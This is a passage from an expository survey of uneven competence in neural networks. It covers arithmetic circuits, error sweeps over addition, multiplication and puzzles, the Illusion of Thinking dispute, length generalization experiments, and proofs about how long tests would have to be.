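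To test this account, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced GPT-J's internal representation of a number with the best-fitting combination of scale and dials. On addition problems, the replacement raised the score of the right answer by 7.2 points, compared with 8.3 for the model's own representation. The fit was poorer for some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, where the figures were 5.2 and 7.9.

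Turning a dial is a general method that works for every pair of numbers. Yet GPT-J, the model that Kantamneni and Tegmark examined most closely, solved only 80.5% of additions of two numbers below 100. Evidence that a model contains a general method therefore doesn't guarantee that the model applies it accurately.

The two accounts may partly describe the same neurons. A neuron that is active when a number leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5 is a heuristic in one account and a reading from the period-5 dial in the other. Based on a small preliminary look at Llama3-8B, *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) suggests another way to reconcile them, in which the heuristic neurons are parts of separate circuits for the units, tens and hundreds. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) mentions another account, in which one pathway estimates the size of a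 sum and a second finds its exact last digit. For 36 + 59, the first puts the sum near 92 and the second finds that it ends in 5, which together give 95.

Small networks can learn a single accurate procedure if researchers train them for it. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained a network to add six-digit numbers accurately and worked out its algorithm. They then copied the network into a larger one, which learned subtraction and used the copied parts for both operations.

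The board game Othello provides a case closer to the conjecture. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 report, examines a network with 25 million parameters that learned to predict legal moves from random games. The researchers found neurons that detect local arrangements of pieces. In three of the eight layers, such neurons recognised 75% of the 1,036 arrangements that make a move legal, with almost no errors. Some of the network's other rules are unreliable. One wrongly marks certain squares as the opponent's, and later layers correct the mistake. Even so, the network's first choice is illegal only 0.01% of the time, so a random sample of 1,000 positions would probably contain no error. The researchers suggest that the errors may be rare edge cases that the rules handle badly, but they had not yet examined them.

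A commenter on the Othello report questioned whether many narrow rules and one algorithm are really different. A standard circuit for adding binary numbers in parallel consists entirely of simple local checks. The checks look unrelated when viewed one at a time, yet the circuit is right for every input of the size it handles. This is perhaps the most important objection to inferring patchy competence from a list of rules. Some networks also do more than match patterns. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found that the chess engine Leela represents good future moves internally and that, in some positions, its choice of move depends on these representations.

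### Whether the mechanism predicts the failures

Nikankin and colleagues located their neurons using only problems the model had solved. This is common practice, but it may miss the causes of failure. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested several circuits in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*. A circuit is a set of components that is supposed to explain how a model does a task. In one task, GPT-2 small reads that Sara and Courtney went to the hospital and that Courtney gave a bone to someone, and must supply the name Sara. The model gets about 0.9% of such sentences wrong. Four circuits matched the full model's answer on 97.3–99.5% of the sentences it got right, but on only 11.4–41.7% of those it got wrong.

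Adding 63 omitted components to one of these circuits raised the share of errors it reproduced from 14% to 75%. Many of the errors depended on the object in the sentence. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the circuit's information about the object with information about a snack, this restored the right name in 107 of 137 cases. The object does not affect the correct answer, so a tester who varied only the names would miss this cause of failure. Circuits did not always reproduce successes better than errors. In a task about completing a program's documentation, one circuit reproduced errors slightly better.

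de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, tried to predict failures directly. They gave 13 models the same 2,000 additions and subtractions in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. The median accuracy was 87% in digits, 36% in English, 18% in Spanish and 7% in Italian. For each model, they identified the units most important for problems in digits, and then measured how much each worded problem relied on them. Where a model hardly used these units, it almost always failed. Where it did use them, it succeeded more often but still unpredictably, so this method is better at predicting failure than success.

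A tester may not need to look inside the model to make such predictions. In Llama-3.1-8B, a simple measure of the model's uncertainty about its next token explained 12% of the variation in correctness in English and 20% in Spanish, compared with 11% and 5% for the internal measure. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) instead trains small classifiers on a model's internal activity to detect whether the first digit of its answer will be wrong. They do little better than chance in the early layers and much better in the later ones.

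Naganna and colleagues asked why a model solves a problem in one format and fails it in another. They found that three Llama-3 models use a shared core of arithmetic neurons for problems written as symbols, words or Python code. When a model had solved a problem in one format but not in another, they copied the activity of these neurons from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions. They conclude that the model has the right neurons for both formats but activates them wrongly in one. However, the copied activity comes from late layers, where the model has largely worked out the answer, so the experiment may partly have copied the answer itself.

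*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) starts from candidate rules instead of neurons, and measures how well each rule predicts a model's answers. This is closer to what a tester needs. A model that ignored units would rank 900 grams above 2 kilograms, and would fail on every pair in which the larger number belongs to the smaller quantity. A tester can describe those pairs in advance and draw tests from them.

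### A small network with a very low average error

*Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (Tsiokos, 2026) uses a purpose-built task in which every right answer is known exactly. The network receives a series of boards, each classed as low, neutral or high by its total. A high board turns a hidden switch on, a low board turns it off, and a neutral board leaves it unchanged. The network must predict the probabilities of the next board's category. When the switch is off, these are 1/2 for low, 1/4 for neutral and 1/4 for high. Turning the switch on swaps the probabilities for low and high.

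In ordinary play, the average error of three trained networks was below 0.0003 bits, where 0 is perfect and a predictor that ignores past boards scores 0.0135. Tsiokos then tested them on 576 constructed histories, each with one low or high board followed by up to eight neutral ones. In the worst case, a network put about a quarter of the total probability on the wrong categories, which is the error it would make if it had the switch in the wrong position. A run of eight neutral boards follows any given board only about once in 65,000 times, so even large errors on such histories would hardly change the average.

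The networks also had trouble near the boundaries between categories. In a later set of three networks, Tsiokos checked all 24,435 possible boards and found that the networks put 58, 328 and 87 of them in the wrong category. The 930 boards with totals within one unit of a boundary value made up 4% of all boards but accounted for 433 of these 473 misreadings (92%). Depending on the network, the failure rate was 6% to 31% on these boards and below 1 in 600 elsewhere. This is a failure pocket, although the networks read most of the boards in it correctly. It resembles the strips of failing inputs that a wrong threshold causes in an ordinary program.

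The later networks made clear errors on 42 histories. Tsiokos traced the errors to a misread board in 20 of these and to faulty memory in 3, but could not explain the other 19. The study covers only one artificial task, with networks of about 40,000 parameters and three training runs per condition. It shows that a trained network can have a tiny average error and still fail severely, but not how common this is in large language models.

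### What a test designer can use

Studying a model's internals can suggest how to divide up the test inputs. For arithmetic, the studies suggest dividing them by the last digit, the size of the answer, the format of the question, and details that should make no difference. If the task has thresholds, the values on either side of each one deserve extra tests. These are only suspicions about where a model might fail, so the tester still has to run the model to find out whether it does.

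For short sums, examining a model's internals is a roundabout way to find failures. There are only 90,601 ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 300, so a tester could run every addition and plot the wrong answers. Internal evidence would be more valuable where checking an answer takes a lot of work, since a tester could use signs that an answer is probably wrong to choose which ones an expert examines first.

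Most of the models in these studies are small by current standards, and they answered in one step. A current model can write out a multiplication line by line or run a program, and its errors may then come from miscopying a digit or losing its place. Even for one-step answers, the findings depend on how the model splits up numbers. Nikankin and colleagues warn that models that process numbers one digit at a time might work differently.

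Longer numbers add sources of error, such as carries and digit alignment. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) reports that, across arithmetic tasks that use equivalent circuits, accuracy falls smoothly as the numbers get longer. These averages could still hide sharp differences between problems of the same length.

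## Evidence from sweeps: how errors vary with digits and length

Researchers can look for such differences with a sweep, in which they run a model on a range of inputs and record where it fails. A sweep needs no access to the model's internals, so it works on the commercial models that most people use. Arithmetic is again a good subject, because a short program can generate any number of problems.

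### Adding numbers of up to 100 digits

In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) ran such a sweep for addition. For each length from 1 to 100 digits, they drew 100 random pairs of numbers and asked each model for the sum, telling it to write just the answer. The models were Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro (with and without the ability to run code) and Gemma 3 27B. They marked leniently, counting a reply as correct if any number in it was the right sum.

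Without code, every model's accuracy fell far below 100% as the numbers got longer, and most models already made a noticeable share of errors at 20 digits. However, models sometimes did better on longer numbers than on shorter ones. GPT-5 had the clearest pattern, with higher accuracy whenever the length was a multiple of three.

This matches the way GPT-5 splits numbers into tokens of three digits, starting from the left. A 60-digit number becomes 20 three-digit tokens, while a 61-digit number also has a one-digit token at the end. A tester who tried only 30, 60 and 90 digits would therefore overestimate GPT-5's accuracy on long numbers in general.

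### Shifted numbers and borderline carries

Two kinds of error account for most of the wrong answers. In a misalignment error, the model adds as if one number were shifted sideways. The correct sum of 555,555 and 123,456 is 679,011, but shifting the first number one place to the left gives 5,555,550 + 123,456 = 5,679,006. Bie and colleagues count an answer as misaligned if its first six digits match a sum with one number shifted by up to ten places. A random answer would pass this test about 0.002% of the time.

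A close-carry error occurs in a column that adds up to 9 or 10, including any carry from the right, and so barely avoids or barely needs a carry. In 10 + 19, the units column adds up to 9, so an answer in the thirties has an extra carry. In 11 + 19, the units column adds up to 10, so an answer in the twenties is missing a carry.

Close-carry and misalignment errors together account for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Claude Opus 4.1 mostly made close-carry errors, while the other two mostly made misalignment errors. Tokenization probably contributes to misalignment. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o, which read digits in threes, most often shifted a number by three places, while the Gemini and Gemma models, which read one digit at a time, usually shifted it by one.

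### Sums of the same length with different risks

Bie and colleagues propose a simple model of close-carry errors. Whenever the model reaches a close carry, it gets it wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others. If a sum has *k* close carries, the chance of getting all of them right is

(1 − *p*)ᵏ.

To check this, they took only sums with exactly 15 close carries, set *p* to match each model's error rate, and compared the observed position of the first carry error with the formula's prediction. The two matched closely for Gemma 3 27B. Several other models made fewer errors at the last close carry than the formula predicts.

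In a random sum, each column has a 19% chance of being a close carry. If no carry comes in from the right, the close carries are the 10 digit pairs, out of 100, that add up to 9 and the 9 pairs that add up to 10. If a carry does come in, they are the 9 pairs that add up to 8 and the 10 that add up to 9, again 19 in total. A random 50-digit sum therefore has 9.5 close carries on average. If *p* is 1%, the model gets them all right about 91% of the time.

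A tester can also build a 50-digit sum in which every column is a close carry by pairing digits that add up to 9, such as 2 with 7 or 6 with 3. With the same *p*, the model gets such a sum right only about 60% of the time. Random sampling would almost never produce one, since only about 1 in 2,100 random 50-digit sums has 20 or more close carries.

So two sums of the same length can differ substantially in difficulty, and average accuracy by length does not show this. But under the formula, however small *p* is, a sum made entirely of close carries can fail at most about 5.3 times as often as a random sum of the same length, because random sums already have 19% as many close carries. That makes competence uneven, but some close carries would have to be much riskier than others to produce a group of sums that nearly always fail while the rest nearly always succeed.

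There is some evidence that errors depend on the digits being added. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied a small model, Qwen3-4B, as it added three ten-digit numbers. For each column they calculated a "carry potential", the total of everything to the right, measured in units of that column. In 123 + 392 + 136, the hundreds column has a carry potential of 1.51, because 23 + 92 + 36 = 151, and it receives a carry of 1. The model's digit was often wrong by one when the carry potential was near a whole number, but rarely when it was near a half.

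Wen and colleagues suggest that the model estimates the potential with random noise and then rounds down. In the best fit, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.05. At a potential of 1.51, noise of that size almost never changes the result. At 0.999, nearly half of the estimates come out above 1, and the model wrongly adds a carry.

In a sum of two numbers, a close carry is a column with a carry potential between 0.9 and 1.1. The constructed sum, in which every pair of digits makes 9, has potentials of 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on, almost on the boundary. If Qwen3-4B's noise applied separately to each column, the model would almost certainly get a 50-digit sum of this kind wrong, and long runs of such columns would be a true failure pocket. The formula with a constant *p* of 1% instead gives a 60% chance of success. The noise model comes from one small model that answers without reasoning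 first, so it may not apply to larger ones, but a few hundred constructed sums would distinguish the two predictions for any particular model. Either way, errors gather at a boundary, as they did when Tsiokos's small networks misread boards with totals near a threshold.

### A smooth curve for average accuracy

In *A Model of Errors in Transformers* (transformers are the type of network behind most language models), Raju and Netrapalli (2026) report a much smoother pattern. They gave about 200,000 prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, all of which could reason before answering. The eight tasks included reversing a list, adding binary numbers and multiplying 7,869 by numbers of increasing length. For most combinations of task and model, a formula with only two adjustable parameters described how accuracy fell with length.

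The formula rests on a simplified account of what goes wrong. As the model produces an answer, its internal state differs slightly from the state that would give the right token. Raju and Netrapalli assume that this difference can point in *q* directions, that its size in each direction is random and follows a bell curve, and that its typical size grows in proportion to the length *c*. The answer is right if the largest difference along the way stays below a fixed threshold. The accuracy *a* is then

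*a* = γ(*q*/2, *q*/(2*rc*²)) / Γ(*q*/2),

where Γ is the gamma function and γ the lower incomplete gamma function. The ratio is just the probability that *q* squared random errors add up to less than the threshold. The parameter *r* measures the noise per token, and *q* is roughly the number of wrong tokens that compete with the right one.

When *q* is 2, the formula reduces to 1 − e^(−1/(*rc*²)). If *r* is 0.0025, for example, accuracy is almost exactly 100% at length 5, 98% at length 10, 63% at length 20 and 22% at length 40. The curve starts flat, then drops around a length of 1/√*r*, which is 20 here.

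For Gemini 2.5 Pro on plain addition, accuracy changed erratically with length, and no choice of *r* and *q* made the formula fit. Raju and Netrapalli suspected that the model was using different methods for different lengths. They wrote a new prompt that avoided the word "addition" and prescribed every step: list the digits of each number, reverse both lists, pair them up, add each pair, carry from left to right, reverse the result and join it into a number. With this prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy followed the formula's curve.

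This supports their explanation, though the new prompt also made the model write out every intermediate result, which may have made its errors more regular whatever method it had used before. If the explanation is right, some patchiness comes from the model's choice of method, and testers who prescribe a method will miss it. In that case, the tests should use the wording that real users would.

Even where the formula fits, each point on the curve averages about 200 random problems, so a rare group of very hard ones would barely change it.

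The two studies seem to disagree about how errors combine. Since every column of a random sum has the same 19% chance of being a close carry, averaging (1 − *p*)ᵏ over random sums of length *c* gives (1 − 0.19*p*)ᶜ, which amounts to a constant, independent chance of error for each digit. Raju and Netrapalli rejected a formula of this kind, with the same chance of error at every output token, because it fitted their data badly. They argue that errors at different tokens are correlated, since a faulty internal representation of an early digit affects every later step that uses it.

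The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Bie and colleagues tested independence only among sums with 15 close carries, and left out sums that went wrong in other ways. Their result concerns where the first carry error falls in sums of roughly similar length, and it would still hold if *p* were higher in longer sums. Misalignment, which the close-carry formula ignores, could also make total accuracy depart from a constant rate per digit. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro appear in both studies, and neither a constant error rate nor the two-parameter curve describes Gemini 2.5 Pro's plain addition well. A direct test would vary the number of close carries and the length of the sums one at a time, holding the other fixed.

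### Multiplication errors that keep the right parity

In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) found that multiplication does not fail at the same boundaries as addition, even though it involves many additions. They gave 16,991 multiplications to five small open models, which had to answer immediately. The problems included every possible pair of one- and two-digit numbers, and random samples of larger problems up to three digits by four.

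For two-digit multiplications by Qwen3.5-2B, errors plotted against carry potential were not concentrated near whole numbers, and the noise model from addition fitted worse than a flat line. Accuracy still generally fell as the number of carries rose. However, carries in multiplication can be much larger than 1, and several partial products contribute to each column.

When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit had the same parity (odd or even) as the right one 92.7% of the time, against about 44% by chance. If the right digit was 4, for example, the model would usually write 0, 2, 6 or 8. This fits the earlier evidence that models represent numbers partly by their remainders, including the remainder after division by 2. In the two highest columns, most errors were off by one, which suggests carrying mistakes.

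The effect was much weaker in two other Qwen models, at 69.5% and 67.9%, and absent in Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-4-E2B. It also did not track accuracy, as Qwen3.5-0.8B solved 60.8% of the problems and Qwen3.5-2B only 56.4%. So a tester cannot assume that errors in one family of models will resemble those in another. Parity is also a property of the wrong answers, not of the problems that produce them, so a tester cannot use it alone to choose which multiplications to try.

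### The "Illusion of Thinking" dispute

The best-known sweep of 2025, Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), used puzzles instead of sums. It tested models that reason in writing before they answer, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. One of the four puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and the models had to list every move.

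In each puzzle, accuracy declined as the puzzle got larger and then collapsed to nearly zero. In the Tower of Hanoi and one other puzzle, the researchers also put the solution method in the prompt, but accuracy still collapsed at about the same size. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lack a general ability to reason through such problems.

Their results were also uneven in ways that size does not explain. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes 11. In that puzzle, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. In the Tower of Hanoi, the model made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but went wrong before move 50 with 12.

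In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply largely written by Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the tests. Models may cut long lists short, sometimes with a note in the output that they are doing so. Even a model that gets 99.99% of tokens right has only a 37% chance of writing 10,000 tokens without an error. The river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three also had no solution. The models mostly succeeded when asked instead for a program that prints the moves for a 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, although Lawsen acknowledged running too few trials for firm conclusions.

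Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible puzzles in a revised version of their paper and noted that most models already failed with three pairs. They also showed that models failed at the Tower of Hanoi long before reaching any output limit. With eight disks, the first error typically came around move 40 of 255. At Lawsen's figure of ten tokens per move, 40 moves take about 400 tokens. A model with 99.99% accuracy per token would write all 400 correctly 96% of the time. The models must have been much less accurate than that, so answer length alone does not explain the collapse.

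*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even when asked for only a few moves of the Tower of Hanoi at a time, the model ran into trouble at around eight disks. On solvable river crossings, it succeeded with as many as 100 pairs when the boat held four, but struggled with four or five pairs when the boat held three, where very few sequences of moves work. The exact rates are uncertain because each puzzle had only ten trials, but the river-crossing result is the clearest case in the dispute of a weak spot in the middle of the range. A sweep that varied only the number of pairs, with the larger boat, would have missed it.

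Raju and Netrapalli suggest that the apparent collapse of reasoning on the Tower of Hanoi may instead be an accumulation of small errors. They gave models a simple rule for finding each move, shuffled the disk labels so that a memorised solution would not help, and asked for the first *c* moves of a ten-disk puzzle. Accuracy again dropped sharply with length, and their noise formula fitted the drop. Accumulated errors would not explain the river-crossing results, however, because the hardest of those puzzles were among the smaller ones.

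### How late-2026 models do

The models in these sweeps are now out of date. Mohsenvand (2026), in *Sketchpad*, tested newer ones on 31 October 2026. The test used sums of 10 to 1,000 digits and products of numbers with 2 to 20 digits, with 20 problems at each of 11 lengths. The models in the table could reason in writing but had no tools.

| Model | Sums of 10, 30 and 100 digits | Sums of 300 digits | Sums of 1,000 digits | Products of 2 to 20 digits |
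|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 60 of 60 | 18 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 120 of 120 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 60 of 60 | 19 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 120 of 120 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 60 of 60 | 18 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 120 of 120 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59 of 60 | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 120 of 120 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 57 of 60 | 6 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 93 of 120 |

The strongest models thus make no visible errors at lengths where their predecessors often failed. Some of the remaining failures happened because the model ran out of space. Of Gemini 4 Argon's 13 errors, 9 came from replies that reached the limit of 32,768 tokens. When GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were wrong, they gave complete answers that looked just like correct ones. These answers differed from the true sum in 1 to 637 digits, so a single bad carry cannot explain all of them.

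For each of the top three models, 180 correct answers on the shorter sums and the products give a 95% upper bound of about 1.7% on the failure rate for that mix of problems. The 60 sums contain about 530 close carries, so if close-carry errors are independent and equally likely, *p* is probably below 0.6%. But random sums almost never contain long runs of close carries, so these results cannot rule out a pocket of errors there. They also don't cover arithmetic in word problems, where a model may fail on one particular number (a later section describes such cases).

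The version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code did far better than the others in Bie and colleagues' sweep, because it usually wrote a short program to do the addition. It still gave wrong answers when it did not use the program or copied the result incorrectly. The length of the numbers is therefore a poor guide to where a model that can run code will fail. A tester would learn more from problems that look easy enough to answer without a tool, and from checking whether the model used one.

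Mohsenvand also built a system that makes sampling unnecessary for the arithmetic itself. A small language model works through a sum on a digital worksheet, but it receives only three cells at a time as input and carries no memory between steps. Only 2,446 different three-cell views are possible, and the model gave the right output for all of them. Mohsenvand proved that any model passing this check makes no mistakes at any length, provided the ordinary software around it moves the view correctly. The system solved all 220 problems.

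A second proof concerns models that can read their own earlier steps, as they do when reasoning in writing. For any finite set of tests, it constructs a model that passes them all but fails on a longer problem. An unwanted signal inside this model grows with the length of the text, and becomes strong enough to change the answer only when the problem is longer than any in the tests. The construction is a worst case, and nothing suggests that commercial models behave in exactly this way. But because such a model is possible, a perfect record up to 1,000 digits does not by itself guarantee the right answer at 2,000, even for models trained to extrapolate.

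## Evidence from training experiments and proofs: length generalization

Companies seldom disclose exactly what their models trained on, so when a commercial model gets a 300-digit sum wrong, outsiders cannot tell whether it was trained on numbers of that length. Researchers who train their own small models choose every example, so they can test a model on inputs that are certainly new to it. Most often they use inputs longer than any seen in training. Correct performance on these inputs is called length generalization, and it suggests that the model has learned a general procedure and not just rules tied to familiar lengths.

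Early results were mostly discouraging. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2021 study by Nogueira and colleagues in which models with 50 million to 3 billion parameters could not add 20-digit numbers after training on 15-digit ones, although training on 30 digits brought some success at 60. In 2022, Anil and colleagues studied parity, the task of telling whether a string contains an even or odd number of 1s. Their models had similar accuracy at the trained lengths, but all did poorly on longer strings, some much worse than others.

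### Adding 100-digit numbers after training on 40

In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer with 25 million parameters that generalized much further. They labelled each digit with a letter for its place, so that 42 + 39 = 81 became a4b2 + a3b9 = a8b1. They also reversed the digits, so that the model started with the units and each carry was available for the next digit. After training on 30 million sums of up to 40 digits, the best of ten models solved more than 98% of 100-digit sums.

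Models extrapolated much further when they were trained on longer sums. Those trained on sums of up to 10 digits did not extrapolate at all, while those trained on 20, 30 and 40 digits reached about 25, 45 and 100 digits respectively.

Length generalization also depended on chance. Ten models were trained on the same data in the same order, with only their random starting weights differing. All ten added numbers of up to 40 digits perfectly, but at 100 digits two of them got almost every sum wrong. In another experiment, with three sets of starting weights and five data orders, results varied widely between data orders even with the same starting weights. A model ten times larger was no more consistent. So perfect scores within the training range did not show which models would work on longer numbers.

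*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) trained small transformers from hundreds of random seeds on sums of up to 35 digits, then tested them on sums of 40 digits. At many model sizes, the accuracies formed two clusters, one high and one low. An average accuracy of 50% could then mean that half the models work and half do not, with hardly any scoring near 50%. As the models got larger, the share of successful runs rose gradually, while the most common result jumped from failure to success.

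Zhao and colleagues found a similar split in a language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They reset its last attention layer and output layer to random values, then trained 80 copies on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the mixture, one cluster of copies scored near 0% because they did not answer in the required format, and the other scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. The split disappeared with more questions or a larger model. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports the same kind of randomness in the Pythia language models, with ten training runs at each of five sizes.

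### A memory task with scattered errors

Inputs can also be unfamiliar without being longer. In *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023), every string had 512 symbols, arranged in pairs of an instruction and a bit. "Write" stores the bit, "ignore" leaves the stored bit unchanged, and "read" means the model must output the stored bit. After "write 0, ignore 1, ignore 0, read", the right answer is 0. In the training strings, about 80% of the instructions were "ignore", 10% "write" and 10% "read".

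Nearly all the trained transformers made no errors on 1,000 new strings of the same kind, with 26,508 reads in total. Liu and colleagues then changed the mix to 98% "ignore" in one test and 10% in another, with about 350,000 reads in each. The standard model was still mostly right on the 98% strings, but it made scattered errors in both tests.

Any of these strings could have appeared in training, but many would have been extremely rare. With the training mix, the chance that a read in the second half of a string follows 100 instructions with no "write" is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000, so the ordinary test probably contained no such read. With 98% "ignore", the chance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, which is about 14,000 times as high.

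Long gaps cannot be the whole explanation, because the models also failed on strings where the last "write" was usually close by. The researchers trained 10,625 transformers, including 500 repeats of the standard one, and found that error rates varied greatly between seeds. Various adjustments to the training reduced the errors, some by a factor of ten or more, but only training on the rare kinds of string came close to removing them. Even then, only 6 of 25 models made no errors. An older type of network called an LSTM, which reads one symbol at a time and updates a memory, made no errors in any of 100 runs.

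These transformers were nearly perfect on average but had real weaknesses, as did Tsiokos's small networks on a similar hidden-switch task. The transformers' errors, however, were thinly spread, and nobody found a short description that identifies the strings they failed on. A tester would be more likely to find such errors by changing how often ordinary parts of the input occur than by looking for one bad pattern.

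### Which tasks extrapolate

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, proposed a way to predict which tasks a transformer will extrapolate on. They used RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to computations a transformer's layers can perform. Their restricted version, RASP-L, has no loops. It can compare two positions in a string or move to the next one, but it cannot do arithmetic on positions, such as finding the middle.

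"What Algorithms Can Transformers Learn? A Study in Length Generalization" conjectures that a transformer is likely to extrapolate to longer inputs if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length, and if the training data is varied enough to rule out any shorter program that works only on inputs like those in training. A short RASP-L program can find the most common symbol in a string. Models trained to do this on strings of at most 10 symbols had a median accuracy of 50% on strings of 60, and training on longer strings raised their accuracy. Parity has no known RASP-L program, and models trained on it did no better than chance on strings five or more symbols longer than those in training.

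The conjecture was hard to prove because RASP-L lacked a complete formal definition. In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) replaced RASP-L with C-RASP, a language based on counting. A C-RASP program can count the positions that meet a condition, add and subtract counts, and compare them. To decide whether a string has more a's than b's, it counts both and compares the totals. To compute parity, it would have to divide a count by two and look at the remainder, and the researchers proved that no combination of these operations can do that.

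They also proved that, for any task with a C-RASP program, an idealised learner will extrapolate once its training strings are long enough. This learner sees every string up to half the target length, fits them all perfectly, and is biased towards simple transformers. Real training meets none of these conditions exactly, but the theory still predicted experimental results well. The researchers trained models on 17 simple formal languages with strings of up to 50 symbols, and tested them on strings of 101 to 150. The models extrapolated on the 13 languages for which the researchers had found C-RASP programs, and failed on the four they had proved have none.

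One of the four consists of strings of a, b and e in which the last letter other than e is b. This is a small version of the flip-flop task, with a and b as the two values to write and e as "ignore". The theory therefore also gives a reason to expect trouble with that task.

*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) questions part of the reasoning behind RASP-L. It argues that a large transformer starts out as a chaotic mixture of computations, so training may not easily find a short program even if one exists. Whether a model fails also depends on how it answers and how it is built. When Zhou, Bradley and colleagues had the model write down the running parity after each 1, most runs solved strings of length 50 perfectly once the training strings were longer than about 35. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) improved extrapolation on parity and addition by running the same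 layers repeatedly, with more passes for harder problems. A tester who knows that a task has no C-RASP program therefore has good reason to doubt a model that answers in one step, but less reason to doubt one that reasons in writing.

### Sums that random tests miss

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues also found large differences within a single task. They trained one set of models to write sums from right to left, and another to write them in the usual order. The usual order requires a longer RASP-L program, because the answer's first digit can depend on a carry that starts at the last digit. Both sets had letter labels on the digits, and both extrapolated to longer random sums.

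The researchers then tested the models on sums with the longest possible chain of carries. In 381 + 619 = 1,000, the carry from the units passes through every column. On 50-digit sums of this kind, the models that wrote in the usual order did not extrapolate at all. Most of those that wrote from right to left solved them perfectly once they had trained on sums of more than about 40 digits.

This is the clearest failure pocket in these experiments. A carry passes through a column only if its two digits add up to 9, which happens one time in ten. The chance that a carry runs the full length of a random 50-digit sum is below 1 in 10⁴⁹, so a random test would almost certainly not include such a sum. Long carry chains are just as rare in random training data, which probably explains the failure. When the researchers trained models on a balanced mix of sums with short and long chains, the models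 that wrote their answers in the usual order extrapolated on the hardest sums too.

These sums consist almost entirely of close carries, which also cause errors in commercial models. However, the training experiments do not show that a current commercial model has the same pocket of failures.

### How long the tests would have to be

Yang and colleagues investigated whether anyone could calculate a length such that a model that is right up to that length must be right at every length. If so, a tester could stop testing there.

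They measure the size of a program by the number of symbols needed to write it. Take two C-RASP programs of size at most *c* that do not accept exactly the same strings, and find the shortest string that separates them, meaning that one program accepts it and the other does not. The length complexity *f(c)* is the largest value this length takes over all such pairs:

*f(c)* = max over pairs (*P*, *P′*) of the length of the shortest string that separates *P* from *P′*.

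If the model and the correct procedure both had size at most *c*, a tester who tried every string up to length *f(c)* would know whether the model is right at all lengths.

Even simple programs can require very long tests. Suppose one program accepts strings with at least a million a's, and another accepts nothing. A million takes only 20 digits to write in binary, so both programs are short, but they agree on every string of fewer than a million symbols. Each extra binary digit doubles the test length needed to tell them apart.

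Fixed-precision transformers round every number to a fixed number of bits, so they can count only up to some threshold. Yang and colleagues prove that the length complexity of these transformers grows exponentially with their size in the worst case. For C-RASP in general, however, no function that a computer could calculate is an upper bound on *f(c)*. This is true even at depth two, where a program can count positions that themselves meet a condition about counts.

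The proof uses Diophantine equations, which are polynomial equations whose solutions must be whole numbers, such as *x*² + *y*² = *z*². No algorithm can decide, for every such equation, whether it has a solution. Yang and colleagues break an equation into steps of the form *x* = *c*, *x* + *y* = *z* and *x* · *y* = *z*, and let the number of x's in a string stand for the value of *x*. A program can check addition by comparing counts, and multiplication by checking that the string has equal blocks. For example, a string for 2 × 3 = 6 has two x's followed by three blocks, each with two z's and a y, plus extra markers that make the blocks easy to compare.

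The resulting program accepts only strings that encode a solution to the equation. If the equation has no solution, the program behaves exactly like one that rejects every string. If someone could calculate an upper bound on *f(c)*, they could run the program on every string up to that length, and if it accepted none, they would know that the equation has no solution. This method would determine whether any given Diophantine equation has a solution, which is impossible, so no one can calculate such a bound.

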